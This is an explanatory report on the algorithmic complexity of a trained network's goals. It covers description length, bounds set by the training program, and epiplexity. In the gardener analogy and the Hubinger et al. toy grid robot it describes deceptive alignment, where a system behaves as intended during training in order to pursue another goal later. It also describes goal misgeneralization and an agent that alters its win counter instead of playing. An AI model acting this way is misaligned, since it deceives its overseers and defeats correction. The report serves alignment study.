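# How complex a trained network's goals can be when the training code is simple

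## The question and the ideas needed to state it

The complexity of a trained neural network's goals is the amount of information needed to specify what the network steers towards. Researchers study it as part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems use their abilities in line with human intentions. Programmers can write the code that trains a network in a few files, but the resulting network consists of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. If the network ends up pursuing something, the information that determines its goals came from somewhere, and it is not obvious how much of that information there can be. The goals may also differ from what the developers intended, because many goals can lead to the same good behaviour during training.

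### How training produces a network

A neural network is a program that passes its input through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights determine what the network does with any input. Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) describes training as a process in which the network makes mistakes on examples and an algorithm adjusts the connections so that it does better. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. It calculates whether increasing or decreasing each weight slightly would reduce the error, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats this many times.

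The training code is the text that programmers write to run this procedure. To produce a network, it needs data (the examples) and an architecture (the layout of units and connections). It also needs a random seed, a number from which the computer generates random-looking choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A network that learns by acting also needs an environment, such as a simulated game. In this report, "training program" means the code together with everything it reads. The program can be much larger than the code, because a short piece of code may read billions or trillions of examples.

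Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a large and varied body of text, which gives it broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, training continues on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own outputs, and the training code rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest. A reward is only a score, without a statement of the goal behind it, and a finite number of scores can fit more than one goal.

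### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it under a stated code or language. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the most general version, now called Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, however long that program takes to run.

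*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares two strings, 0101010101 and 1001011100. The first has an obvious pattern and the second does not. At ten digits the pattern saves nothing, because any program that uses the pattern is longer than the digits themselves. But if the patterned string is two million digits long, a short program can produce it by printing "01" a million times, an example from *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025). In Python this program takes 19 characters, or 152 bits. If the patternless string is extended to the same length by tossing a coin, the shortest program for it is almost certainly an instruction to print followed by all two million digits.

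We can say "almost certainly" because there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most long strings have no short program. Fewer than one in a million strings of a given length have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

No algorithm can compute K(x) exactly for every x. The length of any program that outputs x is an upper bound on K(x), but no general method can prove that a given program is the shortest.

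We often want to measure how much a description adds to what is already known. The conditional complexity K(x given y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. The shortest program that outputs the coin-toss string without any input is about two million bits long. If the program is given a copy of the string with every digit flipped, it only needs the instruction to flip them back. Similarly, the goal "Keep the patient healthy" needs a long description for a system that lacks concepts of bodies and medicine, but perhaps a very short one for a system that already has them.

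### Why the choice of language matters for goals

The 152-bit figure was for Python. In another language the shortest program would have a different length, but the difference is bounded. Any LISP program will run in Python if it is preceded by a LISP interpreter written in Python. So K measured in Python exceeds K measured in LISP by at most the length of that interpreter, and the same argument works in reverse. This result is called the invariance theorem. Changing the language changes K by at most a constant, which depends on the two languages and not on x. Bédard remarks that the constant may be large but does not matter for strings that are long enough.

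Kolmogorov expected the constant for reasonable languages to be within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, in a 1965 passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) quote in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*. That was small enough for his example, the text of *War and Peace*, but it is not small enough for short objects. According to *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012), the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice and badly disturbs estimates for short strings.

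Differences between goals may well be short in this sense. In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates that a network that already has the relevant concepts needs at most about 50 extra bits to aim at one of them rather than another. Suppose one goal is 30 bits shorter than another in Python, and the constant for a second language is 300 bits. Each length can change by up to 300 bits in either direction. In the second language, the first goal could therefore be anything from 630 bits shorter than the other to 570 bits longer, so the theorem does not determine which of the two is simpler.

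Actual languages may agree much better than this worst case, and Carlsmith says only that it is unclear when such constants matter. But a claim that one goal is simpler by a few dozen bits is incomplete without a specified language and some reason to think that training favours short descriptions in that language. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses "complexity measure" and "description language" interchangeably, which is useful because choosing a measure of simplicity means choosing a language.

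### Two-part codes

A description can mix an object's regular features with its accidental ones. A two-part code separates them by first giving a model and then encoding the data with the model's help. For example, if we flip 100 scattered digits in the two-million-digit string of alternating 0s and 1s, the model is still the 152-bit program, and the second part lists the positions of the flipped digits at about 21 bits each. The total is roughly 2,250 bits, compared with two million for the raw string. Vitányi explains in *Meaningful Information* that the shortest description of any object can take the form of a two-part code, in which one part describes a machine and the other gives the program that the machine runs.

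A longer model shortens the total only when it saves more bits in the second part than it adds to the first, which depends on the amount of data. Suppose the exceptions fall on every 20,000th digit instead of being scattered. Adding that rule to the model might take 100 bits, and it removes the whole 2,100-bit list. But the first 40,000 digits contain only two exceptions, which take about 31 bits to list, so a learner that had seen only those digits would do better to leave the rule out. Under the principle of minimum description length, a learner chooses whichever model makes the total shortest. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty et al., 2026) applies this principle to neural networks and shows that such a learner changes which features of the data it relies on as the training set grows.

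### From bits to odds

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to select, among functions that fit the data, those that are simple by some measure. To quantify it, researchers often use a simplicity prior, a probability distribution that gives each hypothesis less weight the longer its description. In the standard version, a description of k bits gets a weight of 2 to the power minus k. According to Bédard, Solomonoff motivated this by imagining a monkey typing 0s and 1s at random on a computer. The chance that it types a particular k-bit program is 2 to the power minus k. The weights of all programs must add up to no more than 1, so no complete program may be the beginning of another, and each has to mark its own end.

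Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so small differences in length produce large odds. A difference of 10 bits gives odds of about a thousand to one, 20 bits about a million to one, and 50 bits about a million billion to one. When two hypotheses fit the training data equally well, the data don't change these odds. The choice of language therefore seems even more important, because a shift of a few dozen bits in relative length is enough to reverse a near-certainty.

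Many long hypotheses can together have as much weight as one short hypothesis. For example, a million hypotheses that are each 20 bits longer than the short one have about the same total weight as it does. Anyone arguing about which goals training will produce therefore has to specify whether they are comparing single goals or whole classes of goals.

The definition of "simple" also has to avoid circularity. Carlsmith warns against using the word to mean "probable beforehand". "The murderer is a man" is more likely than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" simply because the second description adds conditions to the first. But the claim that training favours goals with short descriptions is empirical and could be false.

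### Three gardeners with the same record

Suppose a household that wants healthy plants hires a trainee gardener for a dry spring and corrects every mistake. By June the trainee waters daily, the plants thrive and the corrections have stopped. Three different trainees, Anna, Ben and Carl, could each have behaved this way. Anna has come to care about healthy plants, so she waters less when the autumn rain arrives. Ben has come to aim for wet soil, which kept the plants healthy in the dry spring. He keeps watering skillfully in autumn, and the roots rot. Carl wants to take the household's rare orchids. He knows that a bad spring would end the job before anyone gave him the greenhouse key, so he gardens impeccably until he has it and can take them.

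The intended goal is the one the developers wanted training to produce, which here is healthy plants. Anna shows aligned generalization because she keeps pursuing the intended goal in situations that training did not cover. Ben shows misaligned generalization because his behaviour fits the training data but he pursues something else in new situations. Carl shows deceptive alignment because he behaves as intended during training as a means to a different, long-term goal. Ben and Carl both do harm in the end, but they call for different remedies. A rainy week in April would have exposed Ben, and the household could have corrected him, but Carl would have behaved as intended that week too.

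Ben fails by competently pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from incompetence using an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which doesn't count as pursuing the wrong goal. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent did pursue the wrong goal, expertly following that partner and repeatedly incurring penalties.

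Carl's conduct has further requirements. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines deceptive alignment and gives three conditions for it. The system's goal must extend beyond the next update to its weights, the system must be able to model what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point. In the paper's toy example, a robot on a small grid makes five runs, and the first two are training. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs and to B afterward, it reaches B three times.

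The gardener analogy is misleading in one respect. Carl already had his motives when he arrived, whereas the training program produces a network's goals. When all the kinds of gardener fit the data, the kind that training produces depends, according to Shah and colleagues, on the network's built-in leanings and on chance, including the random starting weights. Simplicity bias is one of these leanings.

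### Code, weights and goals

Arguments on this subject often confuse three quantities. The first is the complexity of the training code, which is usually modest. For example, 100 kilobytes of code is 800,000 bits. The second is the complexity of the trained weights, which can be far greater. Ten billion weights stored at 16 bits each take up 160 billion bits, although a shorter description may exist. The third is the complexity of the learned goal, which is the number of bits needed to specify the outcome that best explains and predicts what the network steers towards, including in situations outside training. That outcome can be hard to identify, and the definition doesn't require the network to store a statement of it.

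None of these sizes can simply be substituted for another. Short training code does not guarantee a short goal, because the code also reads data and a seed, and either may affect the goal. A network with a huge number of weights can still have a simple goal, because most of the weights may hold knowledge and skill, as in a chess-playing network whose only goal is to win. Similarly, Anna and Carl could know exactly the same botany and still have different goals.

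How complex can a learned goal be when the training code is simple? If several goals fit the training data equally well, does a preference for simplicity select the intended one?

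## The limit set by the training program

Rerunning a training program exactly produces the same network. A complete description of the program therefore also describes the network, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity can't be much greater than the program's. This gives an upper bound on the complexity of the weights and, with one more step, of the learned goal.

### Deriving the bound

The argument is easiest to see with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by finding the most similar items in its training data and copying their labels. *Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld, 1990) points out that anyone with the nearest-neighbour program and the training data can build an identical classifier. The classifier's complexity therefore can't exceed the complexity of the data plus that of the program.

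For a neural network, imagine one long program that contains the shortest program for the training code, the shortest program for the data, and the shortest program for the seed together with any randomness that the hardware added. A short instruction at the front unpacks all of this, runs the training and prints the weights. The shortest program that prints the weights can't be longer than this one, so:

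K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed and hardware randomness) + c

Here the code includes the architecture, and the data include any environment the network acts in. The constant c is the length of the instruction at the front, which is the same for every network. Finzi and colleagues give the general rule K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, meaning that applying a function f to x increases its complexity by at most the complexity of f plus a constant.

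The network can be much simpler than the bound allows. If the last line of the training code sets every weight to zero, the network is trivial no matter how much data the code has read. The sum also counts shared information twice, for example when the web text used as data includes a copy of the training code.

To get from weights to goals, suppose that some procedure takes the weights as input and outputs a description of the learned goal. It might run the network in a great many simulated situations and search for the outcome that best predicts what the network does. Then:

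K(goal) ≤ K(weights) + K(procedure) + c

Nobody has a reliable procedure for identifying a trained network's goal, but the bound only requires that one exists. A 10,000-byte procedure adds 80,000 bits to the bound. If the procedure needs a simulated world that the training program doesn't contain, the description of that world counts as well. The bound is therefore informative only when a short procedure can identify the goal.

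### Whether rerunning reproduces the weights

In practice, the same code, data and seed can produce different weights. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) fixed the software version and seed, switched on the software's deterministic settings, and still got different results on three types of graphics processor (GPU).

The cause is rounding. A computer stores each number with limited precision and rounds after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from (a + c) + b. In one of their examples, adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two different orders gives results that still differ in the last digit after rounding to 16 bits. A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPUs split it differently. Over a long training run, the small rounding differences can grow large.

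Much of this variation isn't random. The order in which a chip adds numbers is often a fixed property of the chip, so one description of the chip covers a training run of any length. *Hawkeye* (2026) demonstrates this for matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. Its software reproduced the exact output of NVIDIA GPUs on ordinary processors, given only the type of GPU, and succeeded in every test on matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers.

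Some variation does depend on timing, because delays in reading memory can change the order of operations. A record of the affected rounding decisions is then enough to repeat the run. Srivastava and colleagues had one machine log which way it rounded wherever a second machine might round the other way. With the log, the second machine exactly reproduced the training of an image network with 23 million weights and the fine-tuning of a language model with 117 million. The hardware adds at most the compressed length of such a log to the complexity of the weights.

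Developers can also remove the hardware's contribution. *Verde* (2025) describes a library that fixes the order of arithmetic operations on every type of hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a language model whose whole pretraining run anyone can repeat bit for bit from the released code and data. This exactness makes the model's central calculations several times slower. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), engineers have made reinforcement learning fully reproducible too.

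### A chess network with three sizes

A commenter on Campolo's *Goals and short descriptions* (2020), a post about the complexity of goal-directed behaviour, gave an example modelled on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. In the example, 50,000 bytes of machine code train a network that takes up a billion bytes. The part of the code that checks for checkmate, and so decides the reward, takes up 100 bytes. The commenter asked which of the three figures is the complexity of the trained agent.

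The list of weights is a billion bytes, or 8 billion bits, long. A computer can load this description and start playing right away. Its length is an upper bound on K(weights), but a very loose one.

The training code, which is 50,000 bytes (400,000 bits) long, is another description of the same network. The commenter imagined a machine that spends a year on self-play to calculate the weights and then plays with them. The year doesn't affect the Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on a program's length and not its running time. The system needs no outside data because it generates its own games from the rules in its code. K(weights) is therefore at most about 400,000 bits plus the seed, which is 20,000 times smaller than the list of weights. Finzi and colleagues argue, however, that such figures mislead anyone with limited computing time.

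The 100 bytes, or 800 bits, are the length of the win condition, the goal that the programmers intended and rewarded. The network could learn a different goal, such as producing some feature of the board that nearly always accompanied a win during training.

The training code, not the win condition, sets the upper bound on the learned goal's complexity. Adding the 80,000-bit procedure for identifying the goal brings this bound to about 480,000 bits, or 600 times the length of the win condition. A short reward function therefore doesn't guarantee an equally short learned goal.

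The same discussion includes an even shorter chess program, minimax search, which examines every possible continuation to the end of the game and picks the best move. As the commenter notes, it is barely more complicated than the statement of the goal, and with unlimited time it would play perfectly. But it doesn't describe the trained network. The network makes particular mistakes, and a program that outputs its weights has to reproduce all of them.

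### The budget of a language model

A language model's training data are far larger than its training code. *OPEN-1B* gives the training budget of another open model, OLMo 2 1B, as 4 trillion tokens. A token is a short chunk of text, and *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* puts its average length at about four bytes, so the data take up about 16 trillion bytes. If a good compressor needs one bit for each byte, the data add at most about 16 trillion bits to the trained network's complexity.

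The table compares this illustrative budget with the chess network's. It assumes 100 kilobytes of training code for the language model, a billion weights of 16 bits each, and hardware that adds no randomness.

| Source of information | Chess network | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | 400,000 bits | 800,000 bits |
| Outside data | none | 16 trillion bits |
| Random seed | 64 bits | 64 bits |
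| Whole training program | about 400,000 bits | about 16 trillion bits |
| List of weights | 8 billion bits | 16 billion bits |

The language model's training data are 20 million times the size of its code. Real training code also relies on large software libraries, but even a gigabyte of libraries would add only 8 billion bits, a two-thousandth of the size of the data.

The training program gives the tighter bound for the chess network, but the list of weights does for the language model, where it is a thousandth the length of the training program. A compressed file of the weights always gives an upper bound because, as *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) explains, the file and the software that decompresses it together form a program that outputs the network. The language model's weights are also too small to store all the training text, and must leave out at least 99.9 percent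 of the information in the compressed text.

Short training code therefore limits the goals of the chess network, but not those of the language model.

### What a seed can add, and what true randomness can add

Finzi and colleagues describe how JAX, a widely used library for training networks, turns a short seed into many random-looking numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. A billion starting weights of 16 bits each therefore have a Kolmogorov complexity of at most about 64 bits for the seed plus the length of the generator, even though they may look like 16 billion random bits.

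If the code, data and hardware stay the same, a 64-bit seed can lead to at most 2^64 different networks. The seed adds very little complexity, at most about 64 bits, but it could decide which goal the network learns, because choosing between two goals takes only one bit. One seed could produce a network like Anna, the gardener who cares about healthy plants, and another could produce a network like Ben, the gardener who aims for wet soil.

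A seed and a count can even replace the training data in a description of the network. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) considers repeatedly drawing random weights until a network fits every training example. Someone who knows the seed and the number of draws can then recreate the network without seeing the examples, which affect the description only through that number. If one in 2 to the power 1,000 settings of the weights fits, the number of draws typically takes about 1,000 bits to write down.

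No short program can generate true randomness, such as coin tosses or physical noise. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld show that this randomness can make a network more complex than its data and training procedure combined. Their bound on the network's expected complexity has an extra term for the range of functions that chance could lead the network to compute. If chance picks evenly among 1,024 functions, for example, the term is 10 bits. They note that this term can grow without limit, although for a network with a fixed number of weights it can't exceed the length of the list of weights.

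To show how large the term can get, they describe a learner that sees a million examples of 32-digit binary strings. It learns to tell whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, with 10,000 exceptions. The rule takes a few words to state, but listing which of the roughly 4 billion possible strings are exceptions takes about 200,000 bits. All of those bits are new information if coin tosses determined the exceptions, but if a generator with a 64-bit seed determined them, the seed adds at most about 64 bits.

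Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld identify two places where chance has this effect. When a network can't fit all its training examples, chance may determine which ones it gets wrong. And when the examples don't fully determine the function, networks that behave identically on them may behave differently on other inputs. In this second way, chance could give networks with the same training record different goals.

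They also ran an experiment with 17 small networks that differed only in their starting weights. The task was to classify points by which side of a line they fell on, with about one label in ten reversed. Each network misclassified between 3 and 13 of the 200 training points, and different networks missed different points. On 1,000 new points, the networks made 223 errors on average, but averaging their outputs reduced this to 200. Averaging helps because it reduces the contribution of chance, which would disappear in the average of infinitely many such networks. That average depends only on the data, the training procedure and the instruction to average. A simpler network without a hidden layer made only 169 errors, so most of the extra complexity was of no use. The experiment was tiny by current standards and didn't involve goals, but it shows that networks trained on the same data can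 differ purely by chance.

### The limit on information about human preferences

The bound above limits the total amount of information. A related result limits how much of that information can be about a particular subject, such as what people want.

The mutual information between x and y is the number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately: I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y). Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that processing x can't add much information about y. If a program q computes z from the shortest description of x, then:

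I(z : y) ≤ I(x : y) + K(q) + c

Anyone who has x can run q to get z, so if z helps to describe y, then x together with q helps at least as much. Leonid Levin stated results of this kind in 1974, and *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (Vereshchagin, 2019) gives short proofs.

Now let y be a full description of human preferences, and suppose a network trains in a closed simulator, one that takes no input from people or anything else outside it. Let x be the simulator, training code and seed together, and let z be the weights. The program q only has to run the training, so K(q) is a small constant. The weights therefore contain almost no algorithmic information about human preferences beyond what was already in the simulator, code and seed, however long the training runs. Vereshchagin also proves that a program's output has at most about as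 much information about any other object as the length of the program. For the chess network, that limit is roughly 400,000 bits.

Random noise is very unlikely to add much information about y. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the probability of gaining d bits by chance is at most on the order of 2^−d, so the probability of gaining 20 bits is at most around one in a million. According to Levin's *Forbidden Information*, combining random processes with deterministic ones doesn't get around the limit either. But people can add information by choosing among trained networks. If they inspect 1,024 networks and keep the one they like best, their choice can add up to 10 bits about what they like.

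The limit is also above zero, because people write simulators. A simulated household in which the code rewards clean floors already contains some information about what people want. More speculatively, a vast simulator might contain creatures that evolve preferences like ours. A fairly short program could then generate much of the information about what people want, and the theorem wouldn't rule out a network learning it. The theorem rules out learning only what is truly missing from the training program, such as the details of customs that depend on historical accidents.

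Suppose the intended goal includes 10,000 bits of such details. Training in a closed simulator that lacks them can't produce that goal, however much computing power is used. The developers have to add the information from outside.

Text can provide information about what people want, through laws, complaints, advice and arguments, and the limit of 16 trillion bits leaves plenty of room for it. Human ratings can provide this information too. If people compare 100,000 pairs of answers and mark the better one in each, their choices add at most 100,000 bits to the training program.

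But a network can learn what people want without making it a goal, just as Carl knows what the household wants and uses that knowledge to avoid suspicion. Information from text about human preferences may end up only in the network's world model, where the network can use it to pursue any goal.

### Which goals the bound excludes

The bound does exclude some goals. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of a million chess positions to decide whether a player should seek or avoid it. Stating this goal takes about a million bits, and the chess network's limit is about 480,000, so self-play almost certainly can't produce it.

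For the language model, the bound excludes very little. If a novel of 500,000 characters compresses to 500,000 bits, then 16 billion bits is enough to store 32,000 novels. Hardly anything people would ordinarily call a goal takes close to that many bits to describe.

A harmful goal can have a short description. Taking the orchids is no more complicated a goal than keeping the plants healthy. In the chess system, if the code keeps a count of wins, the goal of maximizing that count could take fewer than 100 bytes to state. A capable agent with that goal might choose to change the count rather than play chess.

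A tighter limit isn't necessarily safer. If the intended goal depends on many details of what people value, it may require a longer description than a crude, harmful goal. Lowering the limit could then exclude the intended goal before the harmful one.

The bound also does not determine which of the permitted goals a network will learn. If one training program could produce Anna, Ben or Carl depending on the seed, the same upper limit applies to all three. To predict which one it will produce, we need evidence about how training selects among goals that fit the same data.

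## Complexity for an observer with limited computation

The chess network can be described by its training code, which is 400,000 bits long, or by its list of weights, which is 8 billion bits long. Getting the weights from the code takes a year of self-play, so anyone who wants to play against the network today needs the weights. Kolmogorov complexity does not count the time needed to run the code. Finzi and colleagues argue that this makes it the wrong measure for any learner with limited computing time, and they propose another, called epiplexity.

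### Short descriptions that take too long to use

A short program can list every theorem that the proof checker Lean accepts. It writes out all possible texts in order of length and keeps the ones that pass the check. Suhas Kotha uses this example in *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* to show that formal mathematics has low complexity in the classical sense. But the program is too slow to be useful to a mathematician, because with an alphabet of 100 characters it would have to check 10^400 texts of 200 characters. Mathematicians instead rely on definitions, lemmas and methods of proof, which take much longer to write down than the program but give results within a lifetime.

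Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The First Law of Complexodynamics* describes the same trade-off in physical systems that follow fixed rules. A program can calculate the state after t steps by applying the rules t times. It only has to store the rules, the starting state and the number t, which takes about 30 bits for a billion steps. But it has to run all billion steps. If we allow only fast programs, the length of the shortest one can grow as a power of t instead of as the logarithm of t.

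Cryptographers use this effect. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) relies on functions that a computer can calculate in time T, but whose output no short program can produce in much less time, even when given the function's input. Similarly, an engineer who has a complete training program but not enough compute to run it may have no short program they can run that produces the trained network, unless some shortcut skips most of the training.

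### Sophistication

Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), has another drawback as a measure of what there is to learn. It mixes structure with randomness, as Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*. The two million coin tosses from the first section have a complexity of about two million bits, five times the limit for the chess network, but they contain nothing to learn.

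Sophistication, an older attempt to measure only the structure, is the length of the model in the shortest two-part code, with no limit on running time. The idea goes back to Kolmogorov, and *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) credits the definition under this name to Koppel and Atlan. For the coin tosses, the model specifies only that the data are some string of two million digits. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes the resulting conclusion that random strings have high complexity and low sophistication.

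*Meaningful Information* describes how to locate the sophistication of a string x. Suppose we limit the model's length and find the shortest total description of x. As we raise the limit, this total falls until it reaches K(x). The model length at which this happens is the sophistication, apart from a small correction. For the string of alternating digits with 100 scattered errors, the total drops to about 2,250 bits once the limit allows the 152-bit program that prints the pattern. The sophistication is therefore about 152 bits, which doesn't include the list of errors.

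Sophistication still assumes unlimited computing time, so even a chess network that takes a year to train can't have a sophistication much above the length of its training code. It is also hard to prove that any particular object has high sophistication. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that every formal system has a limit on how complex it can prove any particular string to be. According to Finzi and colleagues, this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, and it applies to sophistication too.

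Finzi and colleagues show that trying to repair the definition by adding a time limit makes the sophistication of every string trivial. A short program that runs any other program and stops it when the time is up can serve as the "model" for every string, with all the information specific to the string moved into the second part of the code. The original definition excludes general-purpose interpreters by requiring a model that halts on every input, but an interpreter with a timer meets that requirement.

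### The definition of epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues start from a random source of data, X, instead of a single string. In machine learning, X is usually a whole dataset. A model is a program that can, within T steps, calculate the probability of any possible dataset and generate samples with those probabilities. If a model gives a dataset probability p, we can encode that dataset in log₂(1/p) bits, so a dataset with a probability of one in eight takes 3 bits.

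Among all programs P that meet the time limit, let P* be the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average over the datasets that the source could produce. If several programs tie, the shortest wins. The two terms for this best program are the two new quantities:

- Epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|
- Time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

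Epiplexity is the amount of structure worth learning within the time limit. Time-bounded entropy is the amount of information in the data that the best model still cannot predict. The table gives invented figures for three programs that model the same data.

| Program | Running time | Program length | Average length of encoded data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One second | 1,000 bits | 9,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
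| B | One hour | 3,000 bits | 5,000 bits | 8,000 bits |
| C | One year | 500 bits | 2,000 bits | 2,500 bits |

With a limit of one second, only program A qualifies, and the epiplexity is 1,000 bits. With a limit of one hour it rises to 3,000 bits, and with a limit of one year it falls to 500. More time can never increase the total, but it can raise or lower the epiplexity.

### Randomness from a short seed

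A long computation doesn't necessarily produce anything a learner can use. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell apart from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Nobody has proved that these generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they do.

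Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. For an observer with unlimited time, the output contains only 256 bits of randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an efficient observer, the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits. Its epiplexity is hardly more than the length of a program that treats all strings as equally likely.

The proof turns any successful model into a test. Suppose a model saves at least t bits on a string, meaning it gives the string at least 2^t times the probability that coin tossing would. Because probabilities can't add up to more than 1, a truly random string yields such a saving with probability at most 2^−t. The generator's output can't yield it noticeably more often, or the model would be an efficient test that detects the generator. Summing over all t gives an average saving of at most about one bit, so the encoded data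 take up nearly a million bits under any efficient model. The best total for the model and encoded data together is at most a million bits plus a constant, which leaves almost nothing for the model.

The observer has difficulty here because they don't know the seed. Anyone who knows it can reproduce the digits with a short, fast program. *The program is still there* (2026) shows how hard it can be to find such a program. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to calculate and hard to reverse), some strings of N bits each have a fast program of about √N bits, yet no efficient search has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. For a string of a million bits, a fast program of roughly 1,000 bits exists, but an efficient search almost certainly won't find one of 500,000 bits. A trained network could likewise have a short, fast description that nobody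 can find.

The proven guarantees are much weaker for structure than for randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove, again assuming one-way functions exist, that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound grows slowly, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20. The evidence that simple programs can produce a lot of learnable structure is therefore mainly experimental.

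### Three rules of eight bits each

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at the same time. A cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Those three values have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the whole rule, and there are 256 possible rules.

Finzi and colleagues compared rules 15, 30 and 54 on a grid of 64 cells. They started each automaton from a random row and ran it for 1,000 steps to get past the early, untypical behaviour. A transformer, the type of network used for language models, learned to predict from the resulting row what the row would be 48 steps later. They trained transformers of many sizes and estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of data, using a method described in *Requential Coding* (2026) that measures a model by encoding its training.

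Rule 15 produces periodic behaviour. The networks soon predicted it perfectly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. The networks made no progress on rule 30, so the entropy was as high as possible and there was no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 produces patterns that move along the row and collide. The networks kept improving slowly with more computation, so epiplexity was high and entropy was moderate.

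The three programs that generated the data have the same length, ran for the same number of steps, and differ only in their eight-bit rules. So we can't predict how much structure a learner will find in a program's output from just the program's length or the amount of computation it uses.

A learner with enough time wouldn't need all that structure to predict rule 54, because it could apply the eight-bit rule repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues tested this by having transformers predict the row 64 steps ahead. Some had to give the final row directly, while others wrote out every fourth row along the way. With little computation, the direct approach was better, and epiplexity at first rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step approach suddenly became better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the network had learned the rule itself. Finzi and colleagues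 consider this case unusual and expect more computation to reveal more structure in natural data, since simulating the world from the laws of physics is infeasible.

A learner may also need a procedure that the program behind its data never uses. In another experiment, a generator drew up a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each other symbol, and used it to write a sequence of 512 symbols. The transformer saw the sequence and the table with parts deleted. To predict well, it had to look up the remaining probabilities and estimate the missing ones from the sequence. The networks learned to do both, although the generator only looked probabilities up. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the transformer saw all of it or none of it.

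### Chess games in two orders

The order of the data can also matter. Finzi and colleagues took a large collection of online chess games and wrote each game in two ways. One version gave the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the final position first. A short program can convert either version into the other, so their Kolmogorov complexities are almost equal.

The two versions differ for a learner with limited time. Working out the final position from the moves only requires applying each move in turn, but working out plausible moves from the final position requires reconstructing how the game could have gone. The team trained transformers with 1 million to 160 million weights on up to about 5 billion tokens. Both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were higher when the position came first. The difference disappeared when little compute was used, presumably because the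 networks had learned only surface patterns that both versions share.

The team then fine-tuned a network of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two networks did equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the one that had seen positions first was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the harder order forces a network to develop a richer representation of the board. The results fit this explanation, but performance on two tasks can't establish what the networks represent internally.

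Reversing the order takes only a line or two of code, so an edit that barely lengthens the training program can change how much a network learns from the same games.

### How reliable the estimates are

The definition refers to the best program that meets the time limit, but nobody can search through all such programs. Finzi and colleagues search only among neural networks of a particular type, trained in a particular way. For example, if they had not included the step-by-step networks for rule 54, they would have missed the sudden drop and reported a much higher epiplexity at large budgets. They expect such errors not to change the ranking of datasets when the differences are large. Prequential coding, a cruder method they also use, typically gives values several times higher, but the two methods mostly agree on which datasets contain more structure. The estimates are therefore better suited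 to comparing datasets than to stating how many bits a network has learned.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, adds that the result depends on what information the learner already has. A risk model can learn a lot from a simulator of financial crises, but if it receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse. This matters for AI developers because they have the code of their own training programs, but the code helps only a learner with enough computation to run it. In the automaton experiment, the learner lacked the time to apply the eight-bit rule. Giving it the rule could shorten the best total description by little more than eight bits, because any program could already have included the rule.

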